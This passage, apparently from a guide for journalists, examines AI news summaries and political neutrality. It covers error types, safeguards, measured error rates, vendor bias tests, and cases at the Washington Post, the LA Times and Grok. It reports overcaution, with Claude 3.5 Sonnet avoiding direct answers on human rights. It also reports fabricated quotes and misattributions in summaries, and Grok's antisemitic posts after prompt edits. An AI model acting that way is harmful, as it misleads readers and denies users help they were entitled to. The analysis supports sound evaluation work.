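4. The caterer denied this and said inspectors had given the kitchen top marks in May.
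5. All eleven children were back at school by Thursday.

An AI summary of it could go wrong in at least four ways.

| Error | What the summary might contain | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Two of the children went to hospital." | The item doesn't mention a hospital |
| Lost qualification | "Undercooked chicken made eleven children ill." | The health team said only that it may have done, and has no test results yet |
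| Wrong attribution | "The council's health team said the kitchen had been dirty for months." | A parent said it |
| Misleading omission | "Eleven children fell ill after a school lunch on Tuesday. One parent said the kitchen had been dirty for months." | Both sentences are true, but the caterer's denial and the inspection are missing |

The summary with the misleading omission is faithful, because the item supports both sentences. An editor would still object to it, and the British press code forbids misleading as well as inaccurate information. But every summary has to leave something out. Dropping the day the children returned to school might be fine, while dropping the denial is not, and a tool that only looks for false sentences can't distinguish the two omissions.

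### Supplying the source

The most basic safeguard is to give the model the article and tell it to use nothing else, which helps most with invented facts. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States and asked five questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination, a statement without support in the documents. The tools more often described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, or left out who had said something, than invented names or numbers. For example, they presented a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok as fact. In the school item, the same error would produce "The kitchen had been dirty for months".

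The study covers one topic, and one researcher marked all the answers, so its error rates are rough. It is more useful as a guide for sub-editors on what to check in an AI summary, since names and figures may be the parts most likely to be right.

### Requiring quotations and citations

A newsroom can also require the model to link each statement to the passage it came from. One of the three tools, Google's NotebookLM, does this. Two of its 15 answers (13%) contained a hallucination, compared with 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. Hagar and colleagues think the citations helped, but the tools also differed in other ways, and 15 answers is a small sample.

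Direct quotations are easier to check, because a program can search the source for the same words. *AI in journalism*, Tobitt's (2026) list of mishaps, includes a case in which The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. A search of his remarks would have found no match. The same kind of search might have stopped the Norwegian news agency NTB from publishing a story about the telecoms company Telenor that it withdrew within hours in October 2025. According to the AI Incident Database, the story reportedly contained five fabricated quotes and a security director who did not exist.

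But matching the words does not establish who said them. A summary could copy the parent's complaint exactly and attribute it to the health team. A citation can also link to the right sentence when that sentence doesn't support the claim. "Undercooked chicken made eleven children ill" would correctly link to sentence 2, and only a reader who followed the link would see that the summary had dropped the word "may".

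### Checking claims automatically

Developers can add software that compares the finished summary with the article. Older scores such as ROUGE are little help. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person, so losing a single "may" hardly changes the score. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites research that found no correlation between ROUGE scores and faithfulness.

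A named-entity check looks for people, places and organisations that appear in the summary but not in the source. It could have flagged the made-up Telenor director. But it would miss the misattribution in the school item, because the health team and the school kitchen both appear in the source.

An entailment check tests whether a summary's sentence must be true if the source is true. In principle, this catches lost qualifications and wrong attributions as well as inventions. *Abstractiveness Metrics* points out that FactCC, a well-known version, cannot distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication because it gives only a yes or no for each sentence. *HALT-RAG* (2025) notes that developers trained many of these checkers on pairs of single sentences, but a summary often combines facts from different parts of an article. For example, "The eleven children who fell ill on Tuesday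 are back at school" depends on sentences 1 and 5.

Newer checks use a language model to split the summary into claims and judge each one against the article. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a method that checks claims against several sources, uses several models as judges, and then corrects the summary. This might catch a mistake in the article itself, but it might also wrongly change claims from an exclusive because no other outlet has the story yet.

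Some newsrooms already have one model check another. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model reviews them before a journalist does. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system, according to *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026). The second model can reject a good headline or pass a bad one, so its rejection rate doesn't show how often the first model makes errors.

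All these checks start from what is in the summary, so they miss what is absent from it. To find a misleading omission, a checker has to start from the article, decide what matters and look for it in the summary. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) takes a step in this direction by scoring summaries on overlapping events. For the school item, such a method could check whether each text includes the illness, the inspection and the children's return. An editor would still need to say that the inspection matters more than the return.

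### Fine-tuning on house style

The BBC is fine-tuning openly available models on its own data to follow its editorial and style guidelines more closely. Cooper (2025), in *Accuracy, trust, and style*, says that commercial models can be costly and often fall short of BBC style, which has more than 1,200 rules. A related tool, Style Assist, redrafts stories by local reporters whom the BBC funds at regional newspapers. These reporters supply over 250 stories a day, but many go unused, partly because rewriting one in BBC style can take half an hour. In June 2025, the BBC announced public trials of Style Assist and of "at a glance" bullet-point summaries (NewscastStudio, *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools*, 2025).

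Fine-tuning works well for teaching regular habits, such as attributing every allegation. But a model that learns what BBC stories usually contain may also learn to add those things when the source lacks them. If most crime reports in the training data end with a police appeal for witnesses, the model might add an appeal to a story that had none, which would match the house style but be unfaithful to the source.

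The BBC therefore tested accuracy separately from style. Independent assessors broke 2,400 AI-generated sentences into claims and checked whether the source material supported each one. The team also compared the sentences with human-written equivalents, which is good practice because journalists also introduce errors when they rewrite. Cooper does not give the error rate for either the AI or the human sentences.

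### Telling the model to preserve meaning

Written instructions are the cheapest safeguard, and they can address all four kinds of error. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, measured how much they help as part of a larger interview study. They had four language models rewrite 12 published articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences:

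- people aged 16 to 24 who get their news mainly from social media
- radio listeners aged 65 and over
- readers at an intermediate level (B1) in a language that is not their first
- residents of a small town or rural area
- specialists in the subject

The German and English versions were meant to be 120 to 180 words long. A basic prompt asked only for an adaptation of that length for the audience. A longer prompt told the model to change only the form and to keep the facts, who said what, how certain each statement was, who was responsible for what, and the balance between positions. There was one version for each combination, 480 in total.

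A researcher and a journalist then agreed on 31 essential units of information, two to four for each article, such as central claims, important numbers, attributions or qualifications. For the school item, they might choose the illness, the unconfirmed cause and the caterer's denial. Entailment software checked which units each version kept, and its results matched a person's in 91% of 103 sample judgements.

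None of the 480 versions omitted enough to change the article's main idea, but on average they kept only about three-quarters of the essential units.

| Model | Units kept with the basic prompt | Units kept with the longer prompt | Average distance between two audiences' versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2% | 82.1% | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8% | 82.8% | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6% | 79.9% | 0.241 |
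| Qwen3-32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 0.292 |

The longer prompt improved retention by between 2.8 and 8.9 percentage points, but about a fifth of the essential information was still missing. This may be partly because the prompt includes an instruction not to change the facts but none against leaving them out. An editor could instead list the facts that every version must contain, but would have to write a new list for each story.

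The distances in the last column measure how far two audiences got different essential facts from the same article. Yu and colleagues used the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (units in both versions ÷ units in at least one version)

The distance is 0 when two versions keep the same units and 1 when they have none in common. Suppose the teenagers' version of the school item keeps the illness and the unconfirmed cause, while the specialists' version keeps the illness and the denial. They share one unit out of three, so the distance is 0.67. If the specialists' version had kept all three, the distance would be 0.33.

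Among Gemini's versions, those for B1 readers and those for specialists differed most, with a mean distance of 0.323. On average, about a third of the essential units in the two versions appeared in only one of them. Qwen's versions for young people and for rural readers were further apart, at 0.410.

One of the articles was a German report on converting vacant buildings into affordable housing. DeepSeek's version for young readers explained the aims but left out the fact that safety requirements would still apply, which its version for B1 readers included. An editor checking for false statements could have approved both versions, but young readers might still have wondered whether the new flats would be safe.

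The experiment does not establish that the audience caused these differences, because each model wrote only one version for each audience and prompt. Two attempts at the same version might also have kept different facts. Journalists did not write versions for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 31 units a person would have fitted into 150 words. The omitted information matters either way, but a newsroom deciding whether to replace hand-written versions would want results from repeated attempts and from journalists.

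### How often summaries go wrong

Models have improved a great deal at this task. *HALT-RAG* cites a 2020 study in which over 70% of one-sentence news summaries contained hallucinations. The largest recent measurement, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. The summarisers were built into web browsers and not configured by newsrooms, but the results give a good idea of how current models handle news. A language model split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 14.7%.

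The researchers examined 880 summary sentences by hand and found 163 that the source article contradicted or did not support. Only nine of these were complete inventions. Nearly a third of the 163 were attribution errors, which often arose when a summariser merged two speakers, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". Summaries also dropped qualifications. One article reported that Donald Trump had made "few attempts" at reconciliation with a rival, but the summary said he had made none.

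Some of the 163 sentences were not mistakes. In 19 of them the summariser had added accurate background, such as the nationality of a stock index, and another 19 used information from elsewhere on the web page. The check also counted one summary as a contradiction because it corrected the article's wrong title for a book by Anthony Fauci. The 82.8% figure is therefore a fair measure of faithfulness to the articles but slightly understates factual accuracy.

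Counting sentences also makes errors look rarer than they are for readers, who see whole summaries. The nine inventions were in nine different summaries out of 90, so one summary in ten contained something made up. Counting by summary instead of by sentence can also change which tool looks best. Microsoft Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, but only 25.3% of its summaries had no unsupported sentences. That share was 42.1% for Perplexity's browser, Comet, even though fewer of its sentences were supported (83.4%).

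The journalist Hilke Schellmann and a team of academics and journalists counted missing facts, which Xia and colleagues did not, in AI summaries of transcripts and minutes from local government meetings in three American communities. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) reports that summaries of about 200 words contained almost no hallucinations, and that three of the four chatbots did better than people at that length. Summaries of about 500 words contained only about half the facts in the human versions, and more hallucinations. Among the short summaries, the plainest prompt ("Give me a short summary of this document") got higher accuracy ratings than more detailed ones. Chatbots released since the article appeared in August 2025 may do better, but a newsroom should still test each length it plans to publish.

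Newsrooms have published few error rates. At the Norwegian daily Bergens Tidende, AI writes a summary of each finished story, which the reporter and then an editor check. The paper's development editor told Trattner that about one in ten summaries needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. He said hallucinations almost never occur. This is an estimate, and Bergens Tidende helps fund the research centre that Trattner directs, but it is plausible because the model has a narrow task and a finished article to work from.

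Bloomberg said that 99% of its published AI summaries met its editorial standards, according to The Washington Times (2025). But by the end of March 2025 it had corrected at least three dozen of that year's summaries, according to a New York Times count that Price (2025) quotes in *NY Times*. One summary was wrong about when a broader tariff action would take place, although the article correctly reported when Trump would announce tariffs on cars. Another wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Corrections include only the errors that somebody noticed, and readers are unlikely to notice a missing qualification unless they also read the article. An error also got past the guardrails in The Daily Beast's trial of 150-word AI news summaries, as Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

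### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025 The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn the paper's journalism into a podcast for each listener. Before the launch, testers marked sample scripts as pass or fail, which for the newsroom meant publishable or not. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed, according to internal results that Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’*.

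Those figures need some care. The Post had told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, so some of the failures may have been harmless. A verdict on a whole script is also much harsher than one on each sentence. Suppose a script has 40 sentences, and each has a 3% chance of containing an error serious enough to fail it. If the errors are independent, the chance that the script passes is:

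0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

So 70% of scripts would fail even though 97% of sentences were accurate. Hagar and colleagues found that real errors tend to cluster, so more scripts would pass at the same sentence error rate. A product team could report 97% accuracy while editors reported that most scripts were unpublishable, and both would be right. The editors' figure is closer to the listener's experience, since people hear a podcast as a whole.

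Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* describes errors that staff noticed after the launch. Some were minor, such as mispronunciations, but the podcasts also invented and misattributed quotations and presented sources' opinions as the newspaper's own position. Searching the source text for matching words could have caught the invented quotations, but catching the misattributed opinions would have required checking who said what.

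The internal review concluded that further small prompt changes were unlikely to improve the scripts much without adding risk. The product team still recommended a release, with a label warning of possible errors, and planned to work with the newsroom on the remaining problems. After the criticism, the Post told TheWrap, in *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, that the podcast was still in beta and that companies developed digital products this way. The BBC's recommender team launches only after results have stayed above a quality threshold for several weeks. Given the Post's scores, a similar rule would presumably have delayed the podcasts until the scripts improved.

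## Can fairness be built into a language model?

An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side through the views it leaves out or the space it gives each side. Fairness here means presenting contested matters impartially, so it is closer to due impartiality than to the right of reply. AI developers usually call it political neutrality or even-handedness, and several have published tests of it since 2025.

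### Four meanings of impartiality

Suppose a reader asks a newspaper's chatbot, "Should schools require the measles vaccine?" People disagree partly over values, such as how far the state may overrule parents, and partly over facts. Some parents believe the vaccine causes autism, though large studies have found no link. A developer who wants an impartial answer could aim for any of four targets.

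| Target | What a good answer does | How an answer can hit the target and still be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Writes "requirement", not "forced injections" | It gives only one side's arguments, in calm language |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Helps equally well with a speech for the requirement and a speech against it | Both speeches contain false claims |
| Coverage of the main views | Includes public health, parental choice and compromises such as exemptions | It gives a fringe claim as much room as a finding |
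| Weight in proportion to evidence | Makes clear that studies have found no link with autism | It treats the question of values as settled too, as if the studies proved that schools should require the vaccine |

A chatbot designed only to cover both sides might give 100 words to the autism claim and 100 to the studies that contradict it. Even if the wording were neutral, a reader new to the subject would probably conclude that experts were divided. This is false balance, which *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as presenting an established finding and its fringe rejection as comparably credible. A fair answer would give the studies more weight than the autism claim. Equal space makes more sense for the question of parental choice, which no study can settle.

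Neutral wording may be harder to build into a model than it looks, because loaded words are often ordinary ones. Sharma's *It's a feature, not a bug* describes a University of Florida project that analysed word choice in news stories. It found that coverage of Black Lives Matter protesters used words such as "ignite", "erupt" and "spark" even when the marches were peaceful. A model trained on those stories could reproduce this wording without stating anything false.

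### How developers try to build it in

Developers usually start with written principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which describe how each company wants its models to behave. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Someone still has to judge whether a consensus exists, which is easy for vaccines and autism and much harder for the effect of a higher minimum wage on jobs. OpenAI's definition of bias requires a similar judgment, because it counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints".

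Preference training teaches a model to follow such principles. The model writes many responses, people or another model score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic uses a list of character traits as the standard. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is to present objective data without suggesting that people need to change their minds. An editor might accept the second trait for a reader who opposes vaccine requirements on principle, but not for one who opposes them because of a factual mistake. Whoever writes the traits and whoever scores the responses have to make that distinction.

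Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, describe a training method aimed specifically at balance. For each topic, a model first writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. A judge model then places each new answer on a scale between them, from 1 to 5, and an answer at 3 earns the most. On these topics the reward is:

reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

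The two parts of the score are multiplied, so a vague answer scores low even if it is balanced. The researchers also trained the model separately to give direct help. After about 1,000 training prompts, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rose from 20.9% to 61.5% on a measure of consistent rhetoric and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness.

But "balanced" here means halfway between two answers that Google's Gemini wrote. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint moves to the right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any such imbalance. They also intend the method to leave consensus positions unchanged, so someone has to make sure that a question like the autism claim isn't treated as contested.

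System prompts are cheaper and quicker to change. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which a small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which users trusted more. Anthropic includes instructions on neutrality in the system prompt for its own chatbot site, and says they can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. When Phan and colleagues tested those instructions, Claude's rhetoric became more consistent and its answers became less helpful, at roughly the same rate. A newsroom that builds a chatbot on Claude can configure the model to reflect its own perspective instead of adopting Anthropic's instructions. It therefore has to decide how much directness to give up for balance, and cannot assume Anthropic's published scores apply to its own product.

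For questions about current events, developers can also have the model retrieve material from varied sources. The judgement then falls to whoever classifies the sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Requiring sources from both left and right would not solve this, because two such sites, one from each side, could meet the requirement.

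### Anthropic's paired prompts

Developers have political as well as editorial reasons to show that their models are neutral. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its test that November to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

The test measures how a model treats mirrored requests. It contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and a request to argue for the Republicans'. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two responses by comparing their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

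In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. But Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and refused 5% of the time, compared with 35% and 3% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports similar even-handedness scores for the later models Opus 4.7 (95%) and Sonnet 4.6 (96%).

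Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise, but two models can agree because they share a blind spot. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude marked as failing, in which one response only said that the issue was complex and people had different views. An editor would probably side with Claude, because such a vague response doesn't help the person who asked for it.

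The larger problem for journalism is that the test rewards a model for presenting evidence of similar strength on both sides. When the evidence is one-sided, an honest model has to give one user a weaker case than the other, and the grader could lower its score for that. A model that invented support for the weaker side might score higher.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that examines single answers instead of pairs. It has about 500 questions, with five versions of each of 100 topics: liberal and charged, liberal and neutral, neutral, conservative and neutral, conservative and charged. On immigration, for instance, one version asks what role the border plays in security and the economy, while another begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

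- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote as a guide did not score zero. Bias appeared mainly in response to emotionally charged questions, and the liberal ones affected the answers more than the conservative ones.

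OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how often its political answers are biased. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test also leaves out web search, the feature that matters most for news.

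OpenAI's grader leaves room for evidence, since it penalises a dismissive answer only when the dismissal goes beyond factual disagreement. But neither company reports a separate score for whether an answer gives each claim the weight it deserves. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested part of this by putting sceptical questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three open models. The researchers expected the models to become less committed to the science to please the user, but the models did not move towards false balance. That is reassuring about settled science, though editors more often have to weigh evidence that is strong but incomplete.

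### What independent tests find

Phan and colleagues ran newer models on Anthropic's test and on a stricter one of their own. Their test uses 50 pairs of topics with similar roles in American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and checks for 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats and unrepresentative examples. In one pair, GPT-5.5 gave a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack" on Islam, offering criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

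| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Consistent rhetoric in Phan and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B after balance training | 98% | 61.5% |

Most of these models help both sides about equally but describe them in different terms. The second column is a harsher measure partly because it depends on the pairs being alike. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so fair accounts of them should differ, and the judge has to decide by how much.

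Similar asymmetries appear in models' responses about international conflicts. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swapped the countries in otherwise matching requests. Two Qwen models rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. A foreign desk using such a model could ask the same question about two governments and get an analysis of one's conduct but an objection to the question about the other.

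Fairness scores also depend on which AI model does the judging. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges grade the same pairs of texts, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That spread is wider than the gap between the top four models in Anthropic's results, so a difference of two or three points is a poor reason for a newsroom to choose one supplier over another. The judges agreed that gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs, and all 11 models leaned the same way on those topics.

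Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model to write supporting, opposing and neutral texts on 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where the neutral texts fell between the other two. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. The effect of language depended on the topic, so no language had a fixed lean. A publisher with English and Greek editions could therefore give the same model the same instructions and get a different middle ground in each. The wording of the request accounted for 88% of all the variation, so an editor learns very little from testing one phrasing of a question.

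Studies of whether models lean left or right give mixed results. *IssueBench* (2025) found that every model it tested took a clear default stance on at least 70% of issues, most of them issues without a consensus in society. For example, models consistently argued for gender-inclusive language, an issue that divides Americans. In Sweden, researchers collected about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 election issues and found that most models ended up near the middle of the country's politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). These findings are compatible, because a model can take a clear stance on most issues without resembling any one party if its stances come from several. Danish researchers were more critical, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should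 not be used for political advice* (2026). *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives theoretical and methodological reasons to doubt the usual finding that models are neutral to left-leaning.

### Asking both sides

All these tests need someone to define the middle. Jonathan Stray, who had argued that written principles make poor specifications, proposes letting the opposing sides define it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, call a response neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides and wins it equally. More precisely, they first keep only responses on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From these they pick the response with the smallest gap:

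gap = |approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

The researchers took questions from the discussion site Reddit on 20 divisive American issues, collected answers from five models and had 7,434 people rate the answers. They also told GPT 5.4 to argue for each side, and to write a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. Approval scores range from 0 to 1.

| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
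|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers had almost no average lean, partly because they leaned left on some issues and right on others. Both sides approved more of the balanced answers, which came closest to the definition on 60% of issues. People approved of a balanced answer almost as much as they approved of one that took their own side, except on abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%.

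This is good evidence that a simple instruction can produce answers that people on both sides accept. It doesn't cover false balance, because Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, such as carbon taxes, rather than disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Some participants complained of false balance anyway. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Judging answers by approval could also reward omissions. If both parties' budgets would increase the national debt, an answer that left this out might please everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that having to satisfy both sides will encourage factual answers, but they haven't tested this yet.

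### The case that neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no definition or training method can make a model fully neutral. The middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, held by moderates. Declining to take a position helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. In practice, models also learn from biased data and from people with opinions, and a model that is neutral on average can still give one reader a slanted answer.

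Some kinds of neutrality are also incompatible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and his view that neutrality of effect is certainly impossible. Suppose a local paper's chatbot gives equal space to a developer with a large advertising budget and to residents who oppose its plans. The chatbot's aim may be neutral, but readers have already heard the developer's case many times, so the answer will probably help the residents more. Giving the residents less space would even out the effect but make the procedure unfair.

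Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways developers can approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: the model can refuse, avoid the question, set out all reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. Three apply to the whole system, which can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own leanings, or disclose its biases. The last is to have many AI systems with different leanings, much as a country has newspapers of the left and the right. Each approach has drawbacks. For instance, refusing is safe but unhelpful, and setting out all views can lead to false balance and very long answers.

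Their own experiment shows that a model can be too cautious. They asked four models about principles in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and thought direct answers were appropriate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. The model is old, and some people would dispute the researchers' view of when a direct answer is right. But a newsroom whose code commits it to human rights would not want its chatbot to treat them as one opinion among several.

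The argument against perfect neutrality seems sound, but it is a stronger objection to a developer's promise of a model with no political bias than to editorial impartiality. Due impartiality, as Ofcom defines it, depends on judgement and has never required broadcasters to take a position equally distant from every view. A newsroom can meet that standard imperfectly, explain its choices and correct the worst failures.

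### Opposing views at the Los Angeles Times

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times added an AI feature called "Insights" to some of its opinion pieces. It placed each piece on a political scale from left to right, summarised its argument and listed different views on the topic, with links to sources. The paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, presented it as a way to offer readers more varied views. The journalists' union objected that editorial staff had not vetted the analysis.

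The feature caused trouble within a day or so. The columnist Gustavo Arellano had written about the Ku Klux Klan's hold on Anaheim's city council in the 1920s and warned against forgetting it. As a different view, the feature added that some local accounts had portrayed the Klan of that time more as a product of white Protestant culture responding to social change than as a movement driven by hate. Critics accused the paper of softening the Klan's image, and the paper removed the feature from the column.

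Arellano, however, said the AI had got this right, because people in Orange County had long played down the Klan's racism. The sentence even described such accounts as minimising the threat. Read as history, it supported the column's point about forgetting, but it read like a defence of the Klan because it appeared under a heading that promised other views. It would probably have passed a check for faithfulness, and it might also have passed one for neutral wording.

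The design was at fault because it assumed that every opinion piece has a respectable opposing view that readers need to see. That assumption is reasonable for a column on rent control, but the feature should have produced no response to a column against the Klan. It needed either a rule for when to produce no response or an editor who could switch it off before publication. An opinion column has no duty to be impartial, provided readers know it is opinion. A paper that wants wider debate can commission a second columnist, who will have to defend the argument.

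### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also answers posts on Musk's social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts.

In early July, after Musk had complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream media, xAI told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. It later blamed a different change, which had restored old instructions to match the tone of other users' posts and not to worry about causing offence. It is therefore unclear which instruction caused the posts, but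 xAI attributed them to the instructions and not the underlying model.

The less visible changes may matter more to a newsroom. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of its instructions and found that by 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of them, particularly on government and the economy. Its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues, so the edits did not give xAI precise control. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that most chatbots had changed little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one noticeable exception. In the Swedish study of 2026, Grok stood apart from the other five models on migration, crime and gender.

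Yet Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test that November. The test measures whether a model helps both sides equally well when they request it, so a model can score highly and still take sides unprompted. Grok 4.3 later scored only 53% on the test by Phan and colleagues, though this was a different version and probably a different setup. A newsroom that relied on the earlier score would have had no warning of the later result.

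Because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts, outsiders could find the July line about politically incorrect claims and connect it with Grok's posts. If xAI had made the same change through preference training, the published prompts would not have shown it. To detect it, outsiders would have had to ask Grok the same questions before and after, as The New York Times did, and compare the answers.

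## How can a newsroom test whether a system keeps to its values?

A developer's published score for even-handedness is a poor guide to how a model will summarise a newspaper's court reports, so the newspaper needs its own test. Its AI policy is unlikely to provide enough detail for one, since CJR describes most such policies as too broad for daily work.

### From a value to a test

Take the regional paper that puts a three-line AI summary above each court report, and suppose its editors want the summaries to be fair to defendants. They could turn that into a test in six steps:

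1. **Choose the task.** Here it is summarising court reports for publication. A tool that helped reporters search court lists would need a different test.
2. **Write the cases.** Editors pick some past reports at random and others because they are difficult, such as one with the denial in the eighth paragraph or one with two defendants who share a surname.
3. **Define a correct answer.** Many different summaries of a report could be fair, so the editors write rules instead of one ideal summary. A rule might be that any summary mentioning a charge must include a denial if the report has one.
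4. **Pick a scorer.** A program that searches for "denies" is cheap but misses "pleaded not guilty". An editor would catch both, slowly.
5. **Set a threshold.** The editors might allow no false convictions but accept a missing age in one summary in 50. They could also require good results over several weeks, as the BBC does before it launches a recommender.
6. **Repeat the test** after every change of model or prompt.

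The test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it claims to measure, depends largely on the rules. A summary could pass the rule on including denials by adding "he denies it" to two sentences of lurid allegations. The editors should therefore report the result as "denials included" rather than "fairness".

Agreeing on what counts as success can speed up development. USA Today built an AI agent to help journalists request public records. The law differs between states, and officials can reject a request that cites the wrong statute. In GXpress' *USA Today's Davis* (2026), Jessica Davis, the company's vice president of AI product, says the team spent months on an agent that kept getting things slightly wrong. She says the team then worked out with journalists what a successful request required, measured the agent against those criteria and had it ready for use within a week.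 Newsrooms would find it much harder to define a fair summary than a correct statute.

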